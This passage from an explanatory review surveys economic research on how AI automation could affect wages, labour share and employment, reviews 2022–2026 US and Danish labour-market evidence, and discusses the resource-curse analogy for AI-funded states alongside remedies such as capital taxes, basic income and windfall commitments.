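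Wages stay above what machines earn as long as people are scarce in the tasks that only they can do. That ends when the share of tasks machines can do reaches

Φ(Î) = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker, measured so that one unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one worker. With one unit of capital per worker, the threshold is 50%. With 4.6 units, the starting point of their simulations, it is 82%, and with 10 units it is 91%. Beyond the threshold, too many people are competing for the remaining human tasks, so some must do work that machines can also do. The wage then falls to the return on a unit of capital:

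w = R = A

Here R is that return and A is the economy's overall productivity. Wages can therefore collapse while some tasks still need people. In one example with 10 units of capital per worker, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share rises to 91%. People watching wages rise would have little warning of such a collapse.

More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. If the list of human tasks has no end, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year, the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations imply the following:

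| Share of remaining tasks automated per year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse |

The growth rates are illustrative, but the pattern is informative. Faster automation helps workers up to a point because it puts plentiful capital to use. Beyond that point, it makes labor plentiful faster than investment can make it scarce again.

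If the list does end, wages fall to A once machines can do everything, however much people save. Korinek and Suh think the list could end because the human brain has finite computing power. They simulated full automation over 20 years and over five years. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year case, the collapse comes after about three years. With their parameter values, wages end up almost two-thirds below their starting level, while the economy grows by 18% a year.

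In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around year nine, once investment has made workers scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also modeled an economy where minerals or other fixed resources account for 10% of production. Even if automation is slow and the list of human tasks never ends, wages in this model peak after about 10 years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25. Automating research instead raises wages, because faster innovation increases productivity (A). They expect both fixed resources and automated research to matter but did not combine them in one model, so their results don't show whether wages would recover after AGI.

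### Paid for the computing they save

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies where wages end up if AGI can do all work and compute keeps growing. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can grow without. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and live performance may be supplementary.

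He finds that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might suggest that people and AI should specialise in different things. If only people produced energy, for example, a fixed workforce would hold back an otherwise growing economy. It would then be worth putting compute into energy as well, and people would be working alongside machines that could replace them.

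In the long run, output is

Y = A · (Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s)) + N

Q is the economy's total compute, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), their "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace one of them in the most computing-intensive work they can do. The sum covers everyone whose work competes with AI, and N is the output of people who do supplementary work that firms leave to humans. The wage for a skill that competes with AI is

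W(s) = A · CEU(s)

so people earn the value of the computing they save. This is the two-dollar ceiling, applied to a whole economy. Supplementary work pays less than the compute cost of replacing it, since firms would otherwise automate it. A musician or waiter might therefore keep their job without sharing in the economy's growth.

The labour share then falls towards zero because compute keeps growing and the human workforce does not. If the work machines do is worth nine times as much as all human work, wages make up 10% of national income. If it is worth 99 times as much, wages make up 1%, even if nobody's wage has changed.

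The labour share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that all today's computers together perform 10^21 operations a second and one human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18, which makes the world's computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match the world's population. AI may need far less computing than a brain for many jobs, in which case the labour share would fall sooner and the wage ceiling would be lower.

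Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's because the two use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, so workers lose only the gains they made in between, when machines made their remaining tasks more valuable.

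Restrepo's guarantee also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But a zone without AGI would have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. He acknowledges this but expects the harm to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of such resources.

### A smaller share can still mean higher pay

A falling labour share does not by itself mean that wages are falling. The average wage is

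w = λ · Y/L

where λ is the labour share and Y/L is output per hour of work. If automation cuts λ from 60% to 50% but raises output per hour from $100 to $150, the wage rises from $60 to $75.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth in the United States from 1954 to 2019. The share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all 12 rich countries they studied. The size of the effect is doubtful because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour in dollars or euros, so measuring capital in thousands would change the result. The estimates also assume competitive markets, and workers would be worse off if the share fell because companies used market power to keep pay down.

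*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between labour and AI when relative costs change. AI lowers labour's share of income if this elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is well above 1 and above the range of existing estimates.

Those estimates are for technologies that still required human workers. In Restrepo's long-run economy, compute can fully replace the workers who compete with it, so the elasticity is effectively infinite. The historical evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to the next stage of automation but a poor guide to its final stage.

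### What could keep human work valuable

Tasks that resist automation could protect wages for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". With an elasticity of 0.5 between two equally important tasks, output is

Y = 1 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task that the economy completes. If both are 1, output is 0.5. If AI does an unlimited amount of the first task, output only doubles to 1, and almost all the income goes to the people who do the second. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix almost instantly but need a person to decide which matrix to invert.

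Jones and Tonetti simulated the US economy in a model where automation speeds itself up by producing new ideas that lead to more automation. When they based the simulation on the history of the private business sector, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they based it on the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth exploded around 2060, once machines took over the last tasks holding back output. The numbers are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks had been automated in each year.

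Weak links keep labour valuable only while people do those tasks. Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks are complements, yet wages collapse in several of their scenarios because machines take over the remaining tasks too quickly. The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to automate the hardest tasks. Past data are of little use for predicting this if AI learns unfamiliar work faster than earlier machines did.

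Another possibility is that people will pay for human service even when a machine could provide it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects jobs to move into a "relational sector", where customers are paying partly for a human's involvement. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz in which people were willing to pay about twice as much for the same good when they learned that others would be excluded from buying it. In follow-up work with Graelin Mandel, this premium shrank sharply when AI had helped make the product.

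These experiments show that people value exclusivity and associate it with human work, but not that such preferences could support most of the workforce. For wages to keep up with the economy, customers would have to spend a steady or growing share of their income on human service even as machine services improved. Restrepo doubts they would, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His objection is persuasive for medicine but less so for concerts or restaurants, where the performer or host may be the reason people come.

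Korinek and Suh consider jobs that society may reserve for people, such as judge, priest and lawmaker. If there were enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages would keep growing even after AI could do all work. But this protection would last only as long as voters wanted it, and people might stop insisting on human judges if AI proved much fairer.

Manual work may last longer if robots lag behind software. Walking over uneven ground, for example, is easy for people but takes a machine a lot of computing. The lag would protect plumbers and carers from direct replacement, but if AI automated most office work within a few years, millions of people might look for manual jobs at once, and wages for those jobs could fall even before robots can do them. The lag protects wages only if it lasts long enough for investment to create new demand for manual workers, as it does in Korinek and Suh's recovery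 scenario.

### Why the speed of the change matters

Two economies can reach the same wages through very different transitions. Restrepo describes two extremes. If compute is the bottleneck, firms automate each task gradually as compute becomes cheaper, workers have time to move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and better algorithms are the bottleneck, firms can automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Employment in that task then drops suddenly, and workers who can't move to another task take an immediate pay cut.

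Retraining helps only if the new job still pays well when the course ends. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, someone who loses their job after one year and takes a two-year course would graduate at about the time wages collapse. Even a temporary collapse could do lasting damage. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for a decade before doctors are needed again, but by then medical schools would have withered.

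Debts make a sudden fall in wages worse because the payments are fixed in advance. A household that earns $60,000 a year and pays $20,000 on its mortgage spends a third of its income on it. If its pay falls by 40%, the same payment takes 56%. When this happens to many households at once, some default, and their lenders lose money too. If wages fell over 20 years instead, families could repay much of what they owed, and new borrowers could take out smaller loans.

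Governments face a similar problem. Suppose a country raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If total wages fall by a third, it loses 20% of its revenue just as more people need unemployment benefits. It could tax the growing income of machine owners instead, but passing the laws and collecting the money would take time.

Slowing automation could provide that time. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts holding automation back after year 14, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all the output it could have had. A delay of a few years would therefore sacrifice much less output than a permanent one, and would still give households and governments time to prepare.

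## What the labour market shows so far

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass layoffs in the United States. Employers were hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagreed about how much of that decline AI had caused.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payroll for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used its records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and its latest update covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

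Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its starting level instead of 110%), up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment rose by 6% in the sample and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

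The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoff statistics therefore miss most of this change, because they don't count people who were never hired. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed jobs.

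Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, and found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young people may be affected first because AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks more easily than knowledge gained through experience.

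### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms were soon cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in exposed jobs without any help from AI. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences between them:

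| Adjusted for | How far young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth lags behind |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference, although the measure uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes little, so over-hiring in technology can't be the main explanation.

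Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference. It halves the gap and leaves the last two estimates statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 95% confidence level. Perhaps the pandemic damaged graduates' schooling, or demand for them weakened for some reason other than AI. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these explanations.

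Exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic. By mid-2020 they had gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and they have since lost about 30, so roughly 13 points of the fall only reverse the earlier gain. The other 17 took them below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. The decline also continued long after interest rates had peaked, whereas a simple return to normal would have stopped in late 2022.

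The size of the national effect is less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

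### What Danish records add

The ADP data show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2024 about their use of AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived.

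The first version of this work, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. It ruled out average effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, uses records through December 2024 and rules out average effects above 2%. The result holds even for people who use chatbots every day and say they are much more productive. Most users (85%) said they used the time they saved for other tasks, and some had new work, such as checking the AI's output.

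Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused the decline.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't doesn't settle the question, because it would miss two effects. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects better AI, even before its staff use any. It might also cut jobs after losing business to a competitor that uses AI. The records also end before AI agents could complete hours of office work unaided, and the American gap kept widening for at least 18 months after that.

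### How many businesses and workers use AI

About 25% of US business establishments use AI, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any part of a business, so part of the rise since earlier surveys comes from the new wording.

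Surveys of workers show higher AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys published in 2024 and 2025 in which AI use among US workers approached 50%. The Census Bureau instead measures the share of establishments using AI, so a shop with three staff counts as much as a large office. Workers may also use AI without their employer's involvement. In the Danish survey, about 40% of workers whose employers neither promoted nor provided chatbots had used them at work, but only about 7% used them daily.

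Occasional use of AI could change how someone writes emails without changing how many people the firm needs. Daily use is a better guide to possible job losses, though it still doesn't show how much of the job AI does.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reported. That averages about 5,000 a month. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, so the layoffs attributed to AI are roughly 0.3% of a normal month's total.

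Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since automation sounds better to investors than weak sales or earlier over-hiring. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less able to replace workers in those five months, so the counts depend heavily on which companies are cutting jobs and how they explain it. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has also suggested that some companies cut jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not it can do the work of the people they cut.

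The counts can also be too low, because they leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman, using a model that tries to include such effects, estimated in June that AI was on balance reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. That is still small in an economy where employers hire more than five million people a month.

AI has created jobs too. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than trend since 2022. These jobs may not suit a marketing assistant who can't find work, and they end when the building is finished.

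### Unemployment and the labour share

The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4% in November, but the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the rate can fall while the job market gets worse. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

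The labour share, by contrast, was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by only 0.7% after inflation. Workers' share shrank because their average pay, though rising, grew more slowly than their output.

Most of this decline happened before modern AI. The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributes even the recent productivity gains to changes that came before AI. The drop of one percentage point since the first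 quarter of 2026 is unusually fast, but two quarters are too few to show a new trend.

### What a calm labour market can't rule out

Small effects today are weak evidence about the effects of AI that could do most jobs, because employers don't yet have such AI. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in an insurance office and people do the remaining 10%. Each employee can then handle ten times as many claims, and if the number of claims also grows tenfold, nobody loses their job. When AI learns to do the last 10%, the office no longer needs any employees. Earlier employment figures would give little warning of this. Wages might not either, since in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios they rise until shortly before they collapse.

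The current calm in the labour market is only weak evidence against a later collapse. As a rough illustration, someone might think that gradual adjustment and a collapse in the 2030s are equally likely. They might also expect a calm labour market in 2026 with 95% probability if adjustment will be gradual and 80% if a collapse is coming. Seeing the calm should then lower their estimate of a collapse only from 50% to about 46%.

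The calm labour market is stronger evidence against predictions of very fast displacement. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, unemployment was 4%. The prediction could still come true before its deadline in 2030, but the one-year version has failed.

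Forecasts like this, even well-informed ones, also can't show that displacement has begun. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast Amodei's prediction with that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who was looking at much the same labour market but expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years.

Goldman expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, with most layoffs coming in a recession (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). Its economists base this on past recessions, which is when most of the clerical and other routine jobs that never came back were lost. That is a good reason to watch the next recession closely. Low layoffs now are consistent with both this forecast and the view that AI will never displace many people, so they can't confirm either.

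The more gradual view is plausible. In Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes jobs in which AI shrinks the core tasks while checking and supervision grow. The Danish survey found some of this new work. Such work will protect jobs for as long as people are better than AI at checking AI's output, or are more trusted to do it.

### Telling adjustment from collapse

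In a gradual adjustment, exposed occupations shrink while the people who would have worked in them find other jobs at similar pay. In a collapse, the other jobs stop absorbing them. Several measures would help tell the two apart:

| What to watch | Gradual adjustment | Start of a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Employment holds up or falls slowly | The gap among the young spreads to older age groups |
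| Layoffs in exposed jobs | Stay low outside recessions | Rise while the economy is growing |
| People who lose their jobs | Find similar pay within months | Search for longer and accept much less |
| Pay in jobs AI can't yet do | Rises with the wider economy | Falls as displaced workers compete for them |
| Output and hours worked | Both grow over several years | Output grows quickly while hours keep falling |

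One of these measures has already started to worsen. Goldman research reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) found that people who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, with those aged 35 and over worst affected. The other figures look more like gradual adjustment. Experienced workers have kept their jobs and layoffs are low. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours, but over the whole year productivity grew only slightly faster than its long-term average of 2.2%.

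The Danish records were more than a year old when Humlum and Vestergaard published their 2026 paper, which is a long delay if a collapse could unfold within three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks ADP employment by age and exposure to AI, so it could show much sooner whether the decline is spreading to experienced workers. But it doesn't show what happens to people after they leave a firm in the sample, because that requires records that track them into their next job.

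The next recession will be hard to interpret, because layoffs will rise whether or not AI is responsible. The recovery should be more informative. If jobs exposed to AI don't come back but care, construction and other work expands at decent pay, AI will have changed which jobs people do. If output recovers and people still can't find work at their old pay in any occupation, demand for human labour as a whole has probably begun to fall.

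## Why governments may stop depending on their citizens

A government that no longer raised much money from taxes on wages would risk less by ignoring the people who used to earn those wages. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the worst case as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

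### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this danger in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens can also threaten whoever is in power by voting or rebelling. A state that taxes a varied economy collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. The education and money that citizens gain then make them harder to ignore.

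A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, gains much less from its people's work than a state that relies on taxes. It needs enough roads and engineers to get the oil to port, but better schools would add little to its revenue. Drago and Laine argue that such states therefore tend to neglect their people, who have little money to press for more.

If AI replaces labour, every state could come to rely on taxes from AI companies and their business customers, as some states now rely on oil money. The state would then have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. A government that taxed AI companies heavily to support its people might also fall behind countries that didn't.

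Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. They suggest watching the share of a state's revenue that comes from taxes on companies as a warning sign. That share averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil and Norway about 30%. The measure is rough, because Norway is also their main example of a country that handled its oil well.

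Oil is profitable partly because few places have it. If many companies sold similar AI, competition would push their profits down, and people would get the benefit through cheaper services. The comparison with oil works best if a few companies stay far ahead of the rest.

### What oil has done to governments

The analogy implies that states with resource income are less accountable to their people and invest less in them. The evidence is much stronger for lower accountability than for lower investment.

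In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil keeps authoritarian governments in power. When he wrote, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy. However, studies disagree about whether oil weakens democracy in countries that are already democratic, and no other resource is consistently linked to less democracy.

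Taxes seem to be part of the explanation. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, where a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. People may watch public money more closely when they think of it as their own.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) made the main statistical challenge to the resource curse in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They objected that a country's history could make it both undemocratic and dependent on oil, without oil being the cause of its lack of democracy. Using data from 1800 onward, they adjusted for lasting differences between countries and found no curse.

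*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the curse appeared only around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Andersen and Ross think this is because foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry.

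If they are right, resource income protects autocrats when it goes to the government. AI profits that stay with private companies might not have the same effect, although the companies' owners could use the money to buy influence.

Researchers still disagree about whether the resource curse exists, Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, though the two see substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Some political scientists think the pattern only looks global, and that it was produced by events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa, where many oil autocracies are. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, which recently found a huge amount of it.

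The prediction about investment has less support. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that discovered major resources after 1950. Incomes and education levels rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. This suggests that a state that lived on AI income might keep its people healthy and educated while giving them less say.

### Institutions that came before the money

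Countries with similar resources have treated their people very differently:

| Country | Government before the income | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Stable democracy with little corruption | A public fund now holds over $300,000 per person |
| Botswana | Elected government | Diamonds paid for development, and elections continued |
| Oman | Autocracy | Child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010, under the same autocrat |
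| Equatorial Guinea | Autocracy | Infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births over the same period, and the president's circle kept most of the money |

Norway had been a democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service and an active press before it found oil. Botswana held its first elections in 1965 and opened its first big diamond mine in the early 1970s. The party that won those elections governed until it lost the 2024 election and gave up power peacefully.

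*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) looked for the same pattern in 12 countries, comparing each with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. Oil harmed democracy in most cases, but not where democracy was already strong.

This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would already have their institutions in place when AI income arrived. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its government needs Norwegian workers to run the country. No country has yet shown that democracy survives when the state needs almost nobody's work. Drago and Laine conclude in *The Intelligence Curse* that good institutions won't be enough, and want developers to build technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

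Oman and Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions, and each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, attribute the difference in welfare provision between the two countries to their rulers' fear of revolt. They argue that autocrats build welfare states to stay in power when that threat is credible.

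### Democracy as a bargain

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy itself in a similar way in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their account, a rich elite shares power when the alternative is revolution. In a simplified version, people will revolt unless they receive at least

q × (1 − d) × Y

where Y is the country's output, q is the chance that a revolt succeeds and d is the share of output that the fighting destroys. Failed rebels get nothing. If output is 100, a revolt destroys 40% of it and the chance of success is one-half, the elite must leave people at least 30.

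People have no reason to believe the elite's promise to keep paying them after the unrest ends. Giving them the vote is more convincing, because it lets them set taxes in later years too. Democracy can therefore outlast the unrest that produced it, but it is still vulnerable if overthrowing it would cost the elite less than they would lose in taxes.

Automation could weaken revolts as well as strikes, because automated forces would obey orders to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers may refuse to do. If the chance of a successful revolt fell from 50% to 5%, the minimum in the example would fall from 30 to 3. Drago and Laine point to an earlier change in military technology. Bronze was scarce, so a small warrior elite could dominate the battlefield, but iron later made it possible to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power again.

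Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, are more hopeful in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, and that AI might spread that ability by making biological weapons easier to build. They don't want anyone to use such threats, but think societies could find a safer way to keep power widely shared. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

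A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in a comment under the essay that biological weapons are much more dangerous to people than to a state run by machines. A government that feared such attacks would also have a reason to control its population more tightly. The reply is convincing, and Trammell and Patel don't say what the political equivalent of a gym would be. Votes are probably a better source of leverage, provided people use them to secure income and legal protections while the state still needs their work.

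### When capital no longer needs workers

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, is mostly about who would own a fully automated economy. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker gets little use out of extra hammers, so as owners accumulate equipment, each piece earns less and the workers who use it become more valuable. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on returns to capital, and almost all income would eventually go to its owners.

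Ownership is already much more unequal than income. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and automation adds little to the value of an ordinary house. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could bring the income Gini to about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return.

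Large investors can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8%, the first will be 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 years and more than six times as large after 100. Without wages to save, the owner of the smaller fortune has no way to catch up.

Trammell and Patel see a steep worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to contain this. It has to be worldwide because investors can put new money wherever taxes are lowest. If capital earned 100% a year, a country with lower taxes could go from matching its neighbour's capital to having twice as much within a year.

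Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. That would require either machines that can perfectly replace people at everything or a return on capital that stays high forever. Rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner, and if equipment loses 30% of its value each year, investors who want 3% for waiting need a return of 33%. Albrecht thinks capital's share might stop rising at 70% or 80%.

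He adds that workers would bear much of the tax. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 50% tax means that an investment must earn 8% before tax. Fewer projects earn that much, so workers have less equipment and earn lower wages. This is a serious objection during the transition, when most people still depend on wages. But it leaves out the revenue, which the government could use to more than make up for the lost pay. The objection also matters less once people earn little from wages.

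In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz shares Kulveit's doubt that property rights would protect people in such an economy. If they did, he wouldn't mind others owning galaxies as long as everyone lived well, which a very small tax could pay for. But he worries that voters with no economic or military power might be unable to impose even that tax.

### What each remedy secures

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic would start with better statistics and incentives to keep people in work, such as tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs. Wage insurance would pay people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term support such as a basic income or capital accounts, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

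These and similar proposals give people different things, and different people could take them away:

| Remedy | What people get | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Compensation for moving to a lower-paid job | There are no other jobs to take |
| Basic income | A regular payment | A government cuts it |
| Capital account | Investments in their own name | They sell, or the state taxes or seizes them |
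| Public fund | A shared claim on investments | Politicians spend or redirect the money |
| Windfall commitment | Part of a company's very large profits | The company escapes the promise |

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, during a budget crisis, its governor cut the payment roughly in half. The dividend survived, but its recipients can vote and most still support themselves. People who depended entirely on such a payment would lose more if it were cut and have less leverage to prevent that.

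Capital accounts are harder to cancel because each person has a legal claim to particular assets. The US government has begun a small version that gives $1,000 to every American child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 7% annual return, that grows to about $3,400 by age 18, far too little to live on. People in need might also sell their investments and leave their children with nothing, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how fast people can spend from their accounts. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee a say in the company, as Anthropic's share structure shows.

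In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that big companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a national fund, which would pay every adult in cash and shares. Such a fund could give people a stake in AI companies before those companies grew much larger. But it could also make the government less dependent on taxpayers, as oil revenue seems to have done after the 1970s. Giving the shares directly to individuals would reduce that danger.

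A windfall commitment binds the company instead. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers promise, before they know who will succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies may be willing to sign early because the promise costs little when such profits seem unlikely, but keeping it is harder. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns so that profits above the cap would benefit the world. Drago and Laine point out that it later set about removing the cap, just as very large profits were becoming easier to imagine.

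### Countries without AI companies

All the national remedies require a government to have rich companies to tax, but most countries don't have a leading AI company. They could tax the AI services their residents buy, but this would raise less money as residents lost their incomes.

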